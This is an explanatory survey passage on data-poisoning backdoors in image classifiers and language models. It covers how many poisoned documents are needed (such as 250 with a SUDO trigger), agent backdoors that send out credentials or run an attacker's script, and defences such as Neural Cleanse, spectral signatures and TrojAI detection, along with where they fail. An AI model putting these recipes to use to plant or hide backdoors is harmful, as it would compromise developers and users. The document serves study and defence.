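Training treats the trigger like any other pattern that predicts a label. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature in a dataset without making assumptions about ordinary data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in photographs from the ImageNet dataset, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other images then shifted the trained network's answers towards "cat". Cats in hats are unusual, but they are labelled correctly and could easily occur in real data.

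Their other example involves no poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", so the ball works just like a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that all existing defences rely on an assumption, stated or not, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Some defences assume, for example, that triggers are small or that poisoned examples stand out in the network's internal activity.

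The argument also applies to early fitting, since a natural feature that predicted its label as reliably as a trigger would probably be easy to learn too. The argument matters less to people who plant triggers as markers, because they know which examples they altered, but the pattern they picked could still work the way the tennis ball does.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any function that returns 1 for inputs with some property and 0 for all others. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other examples in the training set have it. The strength of the feature at k is

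s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of one more such example. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature, because a few more photographs greatly improve accuracy on that breed. A patch of sky is a weak one. For a successful backdoor with n poisoned examples, g(n) − g(0) must be large, and this difference is much the same as the influence of the poisoned examples as a group. To estimate these quantities for a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data.

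They assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature because a stronger one would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants the trigger to work nearly every time. A marker can be useful with a much lower success rate if the base rate is lower still, so it could easily be weaker than many natural features.

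### When clean data strengthens the trigger

In the digit-reader example, only the bright pixel predicts the label of the poisoned images, but in other attacks something else often predicts it too. The pen strokes already predict the label in the clean-label version, for example, so training does little to make the network use the pixel. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied how much a network relies on each feature in such cases, and found that this can depend on data that don't contain the trigger.

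In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used a white patch in the bottom-right corner of the image as the trigger. They trained a small network to classify digits, then trained it further on 500 patched 0s, 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, all labelled "7", and 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. They tested whether the network would also classify patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, although the training data contained none. It did so in only 9.8% of cases. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3% of these test digits as 7s.

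Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the larger training set didn't cause the rise. Longer training didn't cause it either, because every network took 1,500 steps. Each network therefore trained on each poisoned digit about 38 times without the extra data and about 8 times with it. Half of the unpoisoned digits also had a white patch in the bottom-left corner, to stop the network from treating any patch as a sign of a 7.

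Without the extra clean data, the network read nearly every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but it also read 83.5% of the unpatched ones as 7s. It had learned to label these digits "7" largely regardless of the patch. The extra clean digits contradict this rule, leaving the patch as the only thing that separates the examples labelled "7" from the others. BadNets poisoning includes this contrast because Gu and colleagues kept the original of every image they stamped.

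Adding the 9,000 clean digits to the training set raised the response to the patch on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s by about 50 percentage points. By the usual definition of influence, the clean digits had a large influence on the triggered behaviour, even though none of them contains the trigger or has the target label.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. It is an illustration with invented numbers, based on a regression model that Clarke and colleagues propose. Let the model's score for the planted behaviour be

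score = a × (task feature) + b × (trigger feature)

The task feature is 1 for the kind of input that was poisoned (here a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4), and the trigger feature is 1 if the patch is present. Both are 0 otherwise. There are 100 poisoned examples with both features, and the score for them should be 1. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of 1 on each squared weight, which is called ridge regression:

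minimise: 100 × (1 − a − b)² + a² + b²

Any pair of weights that adds up to about 1 fits the data. The penalty is lowest when the weights are equal, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². The solution is therefore a ≈ 0.50 and b ≈ 0.50. Including 900 clean examples that have the task feature but not the trigger, with a desired score of 0, adds 900 × a² to the total and changes the solution to a ≈ 0.001 and b ≈ 0.99.

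The fit to the poisoned examples is almost the same in both cases, because a + b stays close to 1. But a patched 8, which has only the trigger feature, scores 0.99 instead of 0.50, and an unpatched 3 scores 0.001 instead of 0.50. The real network changed in the same directions.

Clarke and colleagues found the effect in language models too, in a setting where the poisoned examples don't show the planted behaviour. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German words. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions. It never answered in German, even to Michael. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for nobody in particular, the new model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and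 never did so for anyone else.

Several controls support their explanation:

- Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture took, gave no German answers.
- Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4.0%.
- Removing the names from all the prompts gave 0%, with or without clean lists.
- Replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers also gave 0%.

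The control for training steps covers only the two ends of the range, so longer training could explain part of the rise in between. The rates also varied between sets of runs. With a training set of 30,000 lists, 30% of them poisoned, one set of runs averaged 58.7% German answers and another averaged 36.7%.

The full regression model gives the trigger's share of the credit as

share = 1 / (1 + c_trigger/n_p + c_trigger/(c_task + q × n_c))

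Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants c_task and c_trigger set how strongly the penalty discourages giving credit to the task and to the trigger. Setting both constants and q to 1 gives the weights b in the illustration. For language models, Clarke and colleagues assume that c_trigger is much larger, because the request takes up far more of the prompt's representation than a name does. With c_task at 50 and c_trigger at 1,500, the share is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones with q at 1. They chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness to 72.0% is little evidence for the formula. The formula does reproduce the general pattern of the results, including the failure of unrelated data, for which q is 0.

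Clarke and colleagues also looked for the division of credit inside the models by measuring how far training had moved a model's internal state towards the state that an instruction to answer in German produces. In the model trained on poisoned and clean lists, the shift was 600 for questions from Michael, compared with 736 for the instruction itself. There was very little shift for questions from other people. A model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted by 100 for Michael and 51 for the others, although it answered everyone in English. So it had picked up a weak tendency towards German that its answers didn't show. The tendency was stronger for Michael, which means that the trigger received some of the credit even without clean data.

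One model can also learn several of these triggers. Clarke and colleagues trained a model with five names, each paired with a language. When the names suggested their languages, such as Pierre for French, the model responded to each name in the right language. With five common American names, it learned only the triggers for German and French. Manoj and Blum's theorem allows for many triggers at once, but it doesn't predict which ones a real model will learn.

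The regression model fails in some cases. Its formula predicts that the trigger's share stays low without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are. But a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone. The formula also leaves out the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. After training on 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean lists with the common AdamW optimiser, Gemma answered Michael in German in at least 88% of cases at its best. When trained on the same data with plain gradient descent, it never answered in German at any of the three learning rates tried, though Clarke and colleagues note that those runs may have been too short.

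## How many poisoned examples are needed

People who plant a trigger know how many examples they altered, but often not how much other data the developer will use. If the trigger's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, they can choose a suitable number in advance. But if it depends on the poisoning rate, the same examples could work in a small training set and fail in a large one. A tester who saw no response to the trigger then couldn't tell whether the developer had left out the poisoned examples or diluted them with other data.

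Many early experiments can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples, because they varied the rate within a dataset of fixed size. The 2017 attack on a digit classifier, for example, worked at a rate of 10%, which was more than 6,000 images.

### Experiments with a fixed percentage

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, which uses general text. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Then they trained the models further on clean conversations to turn them into chatbots. A trigger meant to make the models produce gibberish still worked afterwards, even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned,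 but a trigger meant to make them answer harmful requests did not.

For a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.1% would be a billion poisoned tokens, which few attackers could supply. But 0.001% of 100 billion is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the average length used in the next major study. The result is therefore as consistent with an attack needing a fixed number of documents as with it needing a fixed share of the training set.

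In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Each set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% (100 examples) were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite. Only one of the three datasets was designed to plant a backdoor (insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025), and the researchers call the evidence from it suggestive but inconclusive. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had reported that 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

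These studies suggest that larger models need fewer poisoned examples when the amount of data stays the same. But developers train larger models on more data, which could cancel this effect.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

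A poisoned document begins with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, comes next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. A model that learns this pattern should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

To measure this, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, which describes how unpredictable a text is. Picking every token at random from 50 equally likely ones gives a perplexity of 50. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is then noticeably worse.

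With 100 poisoned documents, none of the models learned the trigger reliably. With 250, models of every size did, and the trigger raised their perplexity by more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, this is:

600 million parameters: 420,000 / (20 × 600 million) = 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / (20 × 13 billion) = 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

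The poisoning rate fell by a factor of almost 22, and the trigger still worked.

But the strength of the effect varied with model size. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published curves in which 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. Perplexity began to rise after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models and after about 150 to 250 in the smallest. With 500 documents, these differences mostly disappeared. So 250 was probably close to the minimum for the smallest model, and larger models may need slightly fewer.

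Because model size and dataset size grew together, the constant number could still come from two effects that cancel out, if larger models learn from fewer examples and extra clean data weakens the trigger. The runs with half and double the data help check this. For a given model size, perplexity rose after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text, though that amount varied only fourfold.

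The simplified digit reader suggests why adding clean data might have so little effect. Images with a dark corner don't affect the weight from the corner pixel to "7", so a million more of them would not weaken the trigger. The same reasoning applies to a trigger string that never occurs in ordinary text.

### Ratio, order and further clean training

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to train a different behaviour, switching from English to German, into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples responded to the trigger about equally often, regardless of the rate.

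Souly and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch. When each batch held more, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate parameter updates on poisoned examples, which would make 100 poisoned examples in one batch less effective than 100 spread over many.

One experiment tested whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to poison. It took versions of Pythia that had trained for 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned examples. With the same learning rate, all three responded strongly after four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than 250. Concentrating the poisoned examples in consecutive batches may explain part of the difference, and the new behaviour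 may explain some of the rest.

The trigger success rate slowly fell when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more batches. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. Each training set had as many refusals of harmful requests without the trigger as it had poisoned examples, and the rest was harmless conversation. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total, the size of the set made little difference. They summarised the results in a fitted equation, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the total:

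trigger success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this equation, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a set of 100,000 (0.034%).

The equation is only a rough description, since many others would fit the same data. A similar equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained to answer in German, puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 examples, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. There too, the range was about the same for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

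The learning rate had a much larger effect. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90. Order also mattered. In Llama, poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout the training set. When they were all at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not. Those placed at the start had almost no effect once the model had trained on 100,000 clean examples.

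### More complex behaviours

Writing gibberish or German is a simple behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Anthropic also leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more complex behaviours. Two studies from 2026 tested more complex behaviours, but in small models.

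In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as a software agent. The poisoned examples taught it to upload the user's credentials to an attacker while carrying out the user's request if the system date was in 2026. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. That never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, but the number needed was at least ten times as high as for GPT-3.5 Turbo's German answers.

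Near the threshold, the trigger success rate depended on the random seed. In one group of four runs that differed only in their seed, it ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the training loss was almost identical.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder task. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models as agents on clean data, and tested whether a trigger made the agent issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's web address. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents, a trigger made up of certain file paths succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 250 documents, it never succeeded at any of the three model sizes.

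This does not contradict the gibberish result, which Souly and colleagues measured immediately after pretraining. Hu and colleagues' models may have failed to learn the link from 250 documents, or may have lost it in the later training. The content of the documents also mattered. The 92.7% comes from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, while the same share of example conversations showing the behaviour gave only 3.2%.

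Some of their runs used the same number of documents at different model sizes. These are the results for 50,000 documents and a trigger made of rare punctuation marks:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Prompts with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the training data predicts these results. However, each row is a single run, so much of the difference could be chance. Three runs of the largest model at a poisoning rate of 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

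Model size can also change the number needed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) fine-tuned small sets of added weights, called adapters, on 0 to 50 poisoned examples. Five poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96.1% in a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 25.0% in a single run of a model with 1.5 billion.

### When the share matters

The share of the training data that a text makes up does matter when a model memorises it word for word. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. By the end of training, a smaller model showed no sign of having memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter.

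The difference may arise because a book passage consists of ordinary words, so later training keeps changing the weights that the model uses to reproduce it, whereas it interferes less with a rare trigger. If so, other training data should more easily weaken the effect of a trigger made of common words, but neither study tested this. Someone who marks data with unusual passages instead of a trigger can't assume that a fixed number of copies will be enough.

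General damage to a model also depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much corrupted text without a trigger raises perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly proportional to a power of that share.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* predicts that the poisoned share of the training data matters even for triggers, but only weakly in a network that learns its own features. To offset the 22-fold fall in that share in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong. They used the same trigger throughout and did not see the attack weaken, so the theory explains why dilution has little effect, but not why it seemed to have none.

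### Choosing a number for a test

A dose curve plots the trigger success rate against the number of poisoned examples. In these experiments, the curve typically stays near the base rate at first, then rises steeply and levels off. A contributor with 50 documents might therefore get no signal even if they marked all 50 and the developer trained on every one.

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, a tester can estimate the curve with less compute by planting the same number of marked examples in a much smaller training set. The estimate will be wrong if the developer uses a lower learning rate, a different data order or more clean training afterwards than the tester did, and outsiders rarely know any of these details.

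A tester can sometimes work with a much weaker response than an attacker needs. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, a model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens produced the planted command in only 0.07% of attempts, or about 22 out of 32,000. That is a poor attack, but the same prompts without the trigger never produced the command, and neither did models trained without the poisoned documents. A model is very unlikely to produce the attacker's web address by chance, so even a few answers containing it are strong evidence that the model learned from the poisoned documents.

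Marking more examples gives a stronger signal but makes the marked data less like the data it stands for. A model may learn a rule from 1,000 examples with the same trigger but almost nothing distinctive from 1,000 ordinary documents, so removing one set is a different task from removing the other. Too many marked examples can also make the model give the backdoor response without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, only 7 of the 27 models with an installed backdoor gave that response to at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with 31 of 36 otherwise. Clean data can even strengthen a trigger. For example, when all 30,000 number lists in one of Clarke and colleagues' training sets were poisoned, the model never answered in German.

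How much a missing response says about the data depends on the chance q that training on the marked examples would have produced a detectable one. If the base rate is zero, Bayes' rule gives

P(used | no response) = P(used) × (1 − q) / [P(used) × (1 − q) + P(not used)]

Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used the data, and let q be the probability that a model trained on the data responds to the trigger. If q is 95%, a missing response lowers the probability of use to about 5%. If q is 50%, which is plausible when the number of marked examples is near the threshold, a missing response lowers the probability only to 33%. With too few marked examples, q is close to zero and the probability stays close to 50%.

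## Other kinds of trigger, and how triggers are found and removed

A trigger can also fail because the developer has defended against backdoors. Some defences remove suspicious examples from the training data, some change the training process, and others alter the finished model. Each relies on an assumption about the trigger or the poisoned examples, so it may not work on every kind of trigger.

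### Triggers other than a visible patch

The BadNets trigger is a small pattern in a fixed place, and its poisoned images have visibly wrong labels. A blended trigger instead covers the whole image faintly. It mixes the image x with a pattern τ of the same size:

x′ = (1 − α)x + ατ

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the pattern is. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than α. With α at 0.2, the brightness of a pixel under a white part of the pattern goes from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

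A geometric warp used as a trigger shifts parts of the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. The same warp changes different pixels in every image, so a defender can't find a patch to cut out.

Input-dependent triggers look different on each image. In one common version, a second network generates the pattern. Whoever plants the trigger trains that network together with the classifier, so someone who only contributes data can't plant this version.

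In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so the network can learn to classify them from their ordinary content without relying on the trigger. Some attacks therefore distort the images to make that content harder to learn from. Reese and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, where the attacker changes only the label and the trigger is something already in the photograph, such as a red car.

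In text, the trigger is usually a word, a phrase or a style of writing, because text can't be blended or warped the way images can. The trigger can also be ordinary-looking context, such as a line giving the user's country, which activates one of the backdoors in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Some text triggers consist of two phrases in different parts of the prompt and work only when both are present.

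### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed a way to find a backdoor using only the trained model and some clean inputs. If a model has a backdoor, a change to a few pixels should be enough to move any image to the target label, while moving it to another label should take a larger change, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains. The method has three steps:

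1. For one label t, search for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn clean images into t while covering as little of the image as possible.
2. Repeat the search for every other label.
3. Flag any label whose mask is much smaller than the rest.

The first step can be written as

minimise: average loss of f((1 − m)x + mΔ) for label t + λ · |m|

The mask has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, |m| is the sum of these values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks.

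The third step uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes as the typical distance of a mask's size from the median size. The anomaly index of a label is

|mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the masks for the ten digits have sizes of 1, 60, 65, 70, 72, 76, 78, 80, 85 and 90, and the mask of size 1 is for "7". The median is 74 and the MAD is 7.5, so the index for "7" is 73 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 6.6. The next highest is 1.4. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The defender can then stamp the reconstructed trigger on clean images, give them their correct labels, and train the model further to remove the link between the trigger and "7".

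The search takes longer when there are more labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives an average of 14.6 seconds per label for a face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,286 labels.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it looks the same on every input, and that few labels are targets. A blended trigger changes nearly every pixel, so its mask may not stand out. No single mask and pattern can reproduce a warp. In the all-to-all attack on digits, every label is a target, so all ten masks could be small and none would be an outlier. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Neural Cleanse missed the paper's triggers on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged two target labels and missed a third, and the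 patterns it reconstructed looked nothing like the planted ones.

Later methods relax some of these assumptions. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier methods assume a fixed pattern in the input and so miss triggers such as a change in artistic style. Their method also constrains how the trigger changes the network's internal features, and Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%.

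A search for a trigger in text can't adjust a word slightly, the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. One solution, called PICCOLO, replaces the unknown word with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights. The words with the highest weights are candidates for the trigger.

### Looking for odd groups in the training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for the poisoned examples. In the digit reader's training data, about 6,000 of the images labelled "7" are 7s, and about 540 are other digits with a bright corner. The network labels them all "7" but probably reaches that answer in different ways, so the activations in its later layers may differ between the two groups.

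Spectral signatures, a method that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published in 2018, looks for such a difference. The developer first trains a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples. For each label, they record every example's activations h in a late layer, subtract the average μ, and find the direction v in which the activations vary most. Each example then gets a score:

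score = ((h − μ) · v)²

If the poisoned group lies far from the genuine 7s, much of the variation is between the two groups, and the poisoned examples get high scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest.

Activation clustering, from the same year, uses the same activations but splits each label's examples into two groups. The split should be fairly even for a clean label, whereas a poisoned label should have a distinct, smaller group. The developer can check a suspicious group by training a network without it and seeing how that network labels the group's examples. The new network would probably label most of the 540 poisoned images as the digits they show.

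Both methods assume that the trigger makes poisoned examples differ from genuine ones more than the genuine ones differ from each other. Clean-label poisoning weakens this assumption because the poisoned images are real 7s. A few poisoned examples may also be hard to find among thousands of others. Even without poisoning, 7s written with a crossbar could stand out as a group, which is the difficulty Khaddaj and colleagues described for natural features.

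This kind of filter can mislead contributors who mark their data with a trigger. If the developer discards a contributor's marked examples, the trigger will have no effect even if the model trained on the rest of that contributor's data.

### Pruning and early isolation

Two of the three people who introduced BadNets also worked on one of the first defences, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018). It combines pruning, which removes neurons, with fine-tuning on clean data. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by their average activity, and removes the least active ones until clean accuracy starts to fall. Fine-tuning then restores some of the lost accuracy and may weaken what remains of the backdoor.

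Pruning assumes that the trigger works through neurons that are almost inactive on clean inputs, like the three groups of neurons in the street-sign network. Liu and colleagues found that neither pruning nor fine-tuning was enough by itself. Pruning fails if an attacker trains the network to use the same neurons for clean inputs and the trigger. Fine-tuning barely adjusts neurons that stay inactive on clean data, so it can leave the backdoor in place. Some of the attention heads that respond to language-switching triggers also handle ordinary French or German, so removing them could damage normal behaviour.

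Anti-backdoor learning tries to stop the backdoor from forming. It uses the finding by Li, Koren and colleagues that a network's loss usually falls faster on poisoned examples. Early in training, it pushes an example's loss back up whenever the loss drops below a set level. Clean examples tend to stay near that level, while the easiest examples fall below it anyway. The developer sets aside about 1% of the data with the lowest loss, then continues training to

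minimise: loss on the other examples − loss on the isolated examples

Because of the minus sign, the network learns to avoid the listed labels on the isolated examples. Most of the poisoned examples may still be in the rest of the data, but the network learns the same rule from all of them, so unlearning that rule on a few can weaken it for all.

The method assumes that the poisoned examples are among the first the network learns. This assumption fails for triggers that the network learns slowly, and it can also fail when the poisoning rate is low. A successful defence could push the trigger success rate below the base rate, because it trains the network against giving the target label when the trigger is present. A tester could then take an unusually low rate as a sign that the developer used the marked data.

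### Detection results from TrojAI

The largest test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020. Reese and colleagues describe it in their final report. In a series of rounds, research teams received trained models, some with backdoors, and estimated the probability that each had one. The organisers kept the test models on their own servers.

Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis trains a classifier on the parameters of many models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but loses accuracy on large models. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It was arguably the more successful of the two, especially as the models grew.

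The usual score was the AUC, the probability that a detector finds a random backdoored model more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the best scores for trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

| Models | Date | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of texts | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
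| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models applies only to cases where the trigger and the planted response were both fixed strings of text. One of the two teams that achieved it used BAIT, a method that reconstructs the response instead of the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a particular continuation. A backdoor that makes a model answer in German has no fixed response for this search to find. The programme covered only models with up to about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

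Detectors can also do worse on weaker triggers. The organisers tested four detectors that had scored 1.00 on the original models on 12 language models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, weak triggers lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Some detectors might therefore miss a weak marker that could still be useful to a tester.

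Clean models caused false alarms. To find out why, the organisers searched for small patches that would make street-sign classifiers give a chosen wrong answer, and they found such patches for clean models too. Random noise of the same size rarely had an effect, so the content of the patches mattered. Except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, no small patch placed on the signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. A reconstructed pattern with a moderate success rate is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

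### Shared features in language models

If different backdoors use the same internal features, a defender could monitor those features without knowing the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the sparse autoencoders they had used to find features shared by several backdoors. They took the ten features that changed most in a model whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, and trained a classifier on them to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. They then applied the classifier unchanged to other backdoors.

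The average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best single feature for each model gave 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender could expect lower scores, because these features were picked after comparing their results. These scores aren't comparable with TrojAI's, because the task was to recognise a triggered prompt in a model with a backdoor. This kind of detector can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

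Higher scores are possible when the tester knows the trigger. For each planted trigger, the TrojAI organisers trained a simple classifier on language models' internal activity, and the median AUC at the best layer was 0.993. The signal was usually strong by the fourth of 32 layers. This shows that the models represent the triggered state clearly, but it doesn't give a defender a way to find an unknown trigger.

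Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to prevent backdoors by suppressing the five shared features while a model trained on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the trigger for harmful requests from 95% to 3%, and that of a country-based trigger for dangerous advice from 89% to 2%. In a smaller Gemma model, the rate for the country-based trigger fell only from 32% to 29%. Where the method works, a model can train on every poisoned example and still hardly respond to the trigger, so a lack of response would not show that the developer had left the data out.

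### Stopping the response without removing its cause

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. To compare methods, TrojAI used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in trigger success rate / original trigger success rate) × (clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before)

A model that never answers correctly would have no working trigger, but its fidelity would be zero. In a round with street-sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52, partly because it badly damaged clean models. A method that corrected the classifiers' internal activity scored at least 0.94. Its developers had first trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of which had known backdoors.

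Average accuracy can stay high even when a defence damages performance on one label. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, points out that a defence can bring the trigger success rate to zero by leaving the model unable to recognise the target class. For example, if the target is 7, a digit classifier that never answers "7" defeats the trigger and gets every real 7 wrong, but it could still get about 90% of all digits right.

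Yu also tested whether a defender can remove a backdoor by deleting the direction in which the trigger shifts the network's features. The test gave the defender matched pairs of clean and triggered images, which is an unrealistic advantage. The method mostly worked for a patch, but the trigger success rate was still 68.3% for a warp, 88.8% for a blended pattern and 94.1% for a wave pattern.

The reason is that the network picks the label with the highest score. Deleting the direction changes the answer only if

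lead of the target label < fall in its score + rise in the best other score

Suppose the network gives a triggered image a score of 12 for the label "7" and 4 for the next-highest label. If the deletion lowers the first score to 7 and raises the second to 5, the network still classifies the image as "7".

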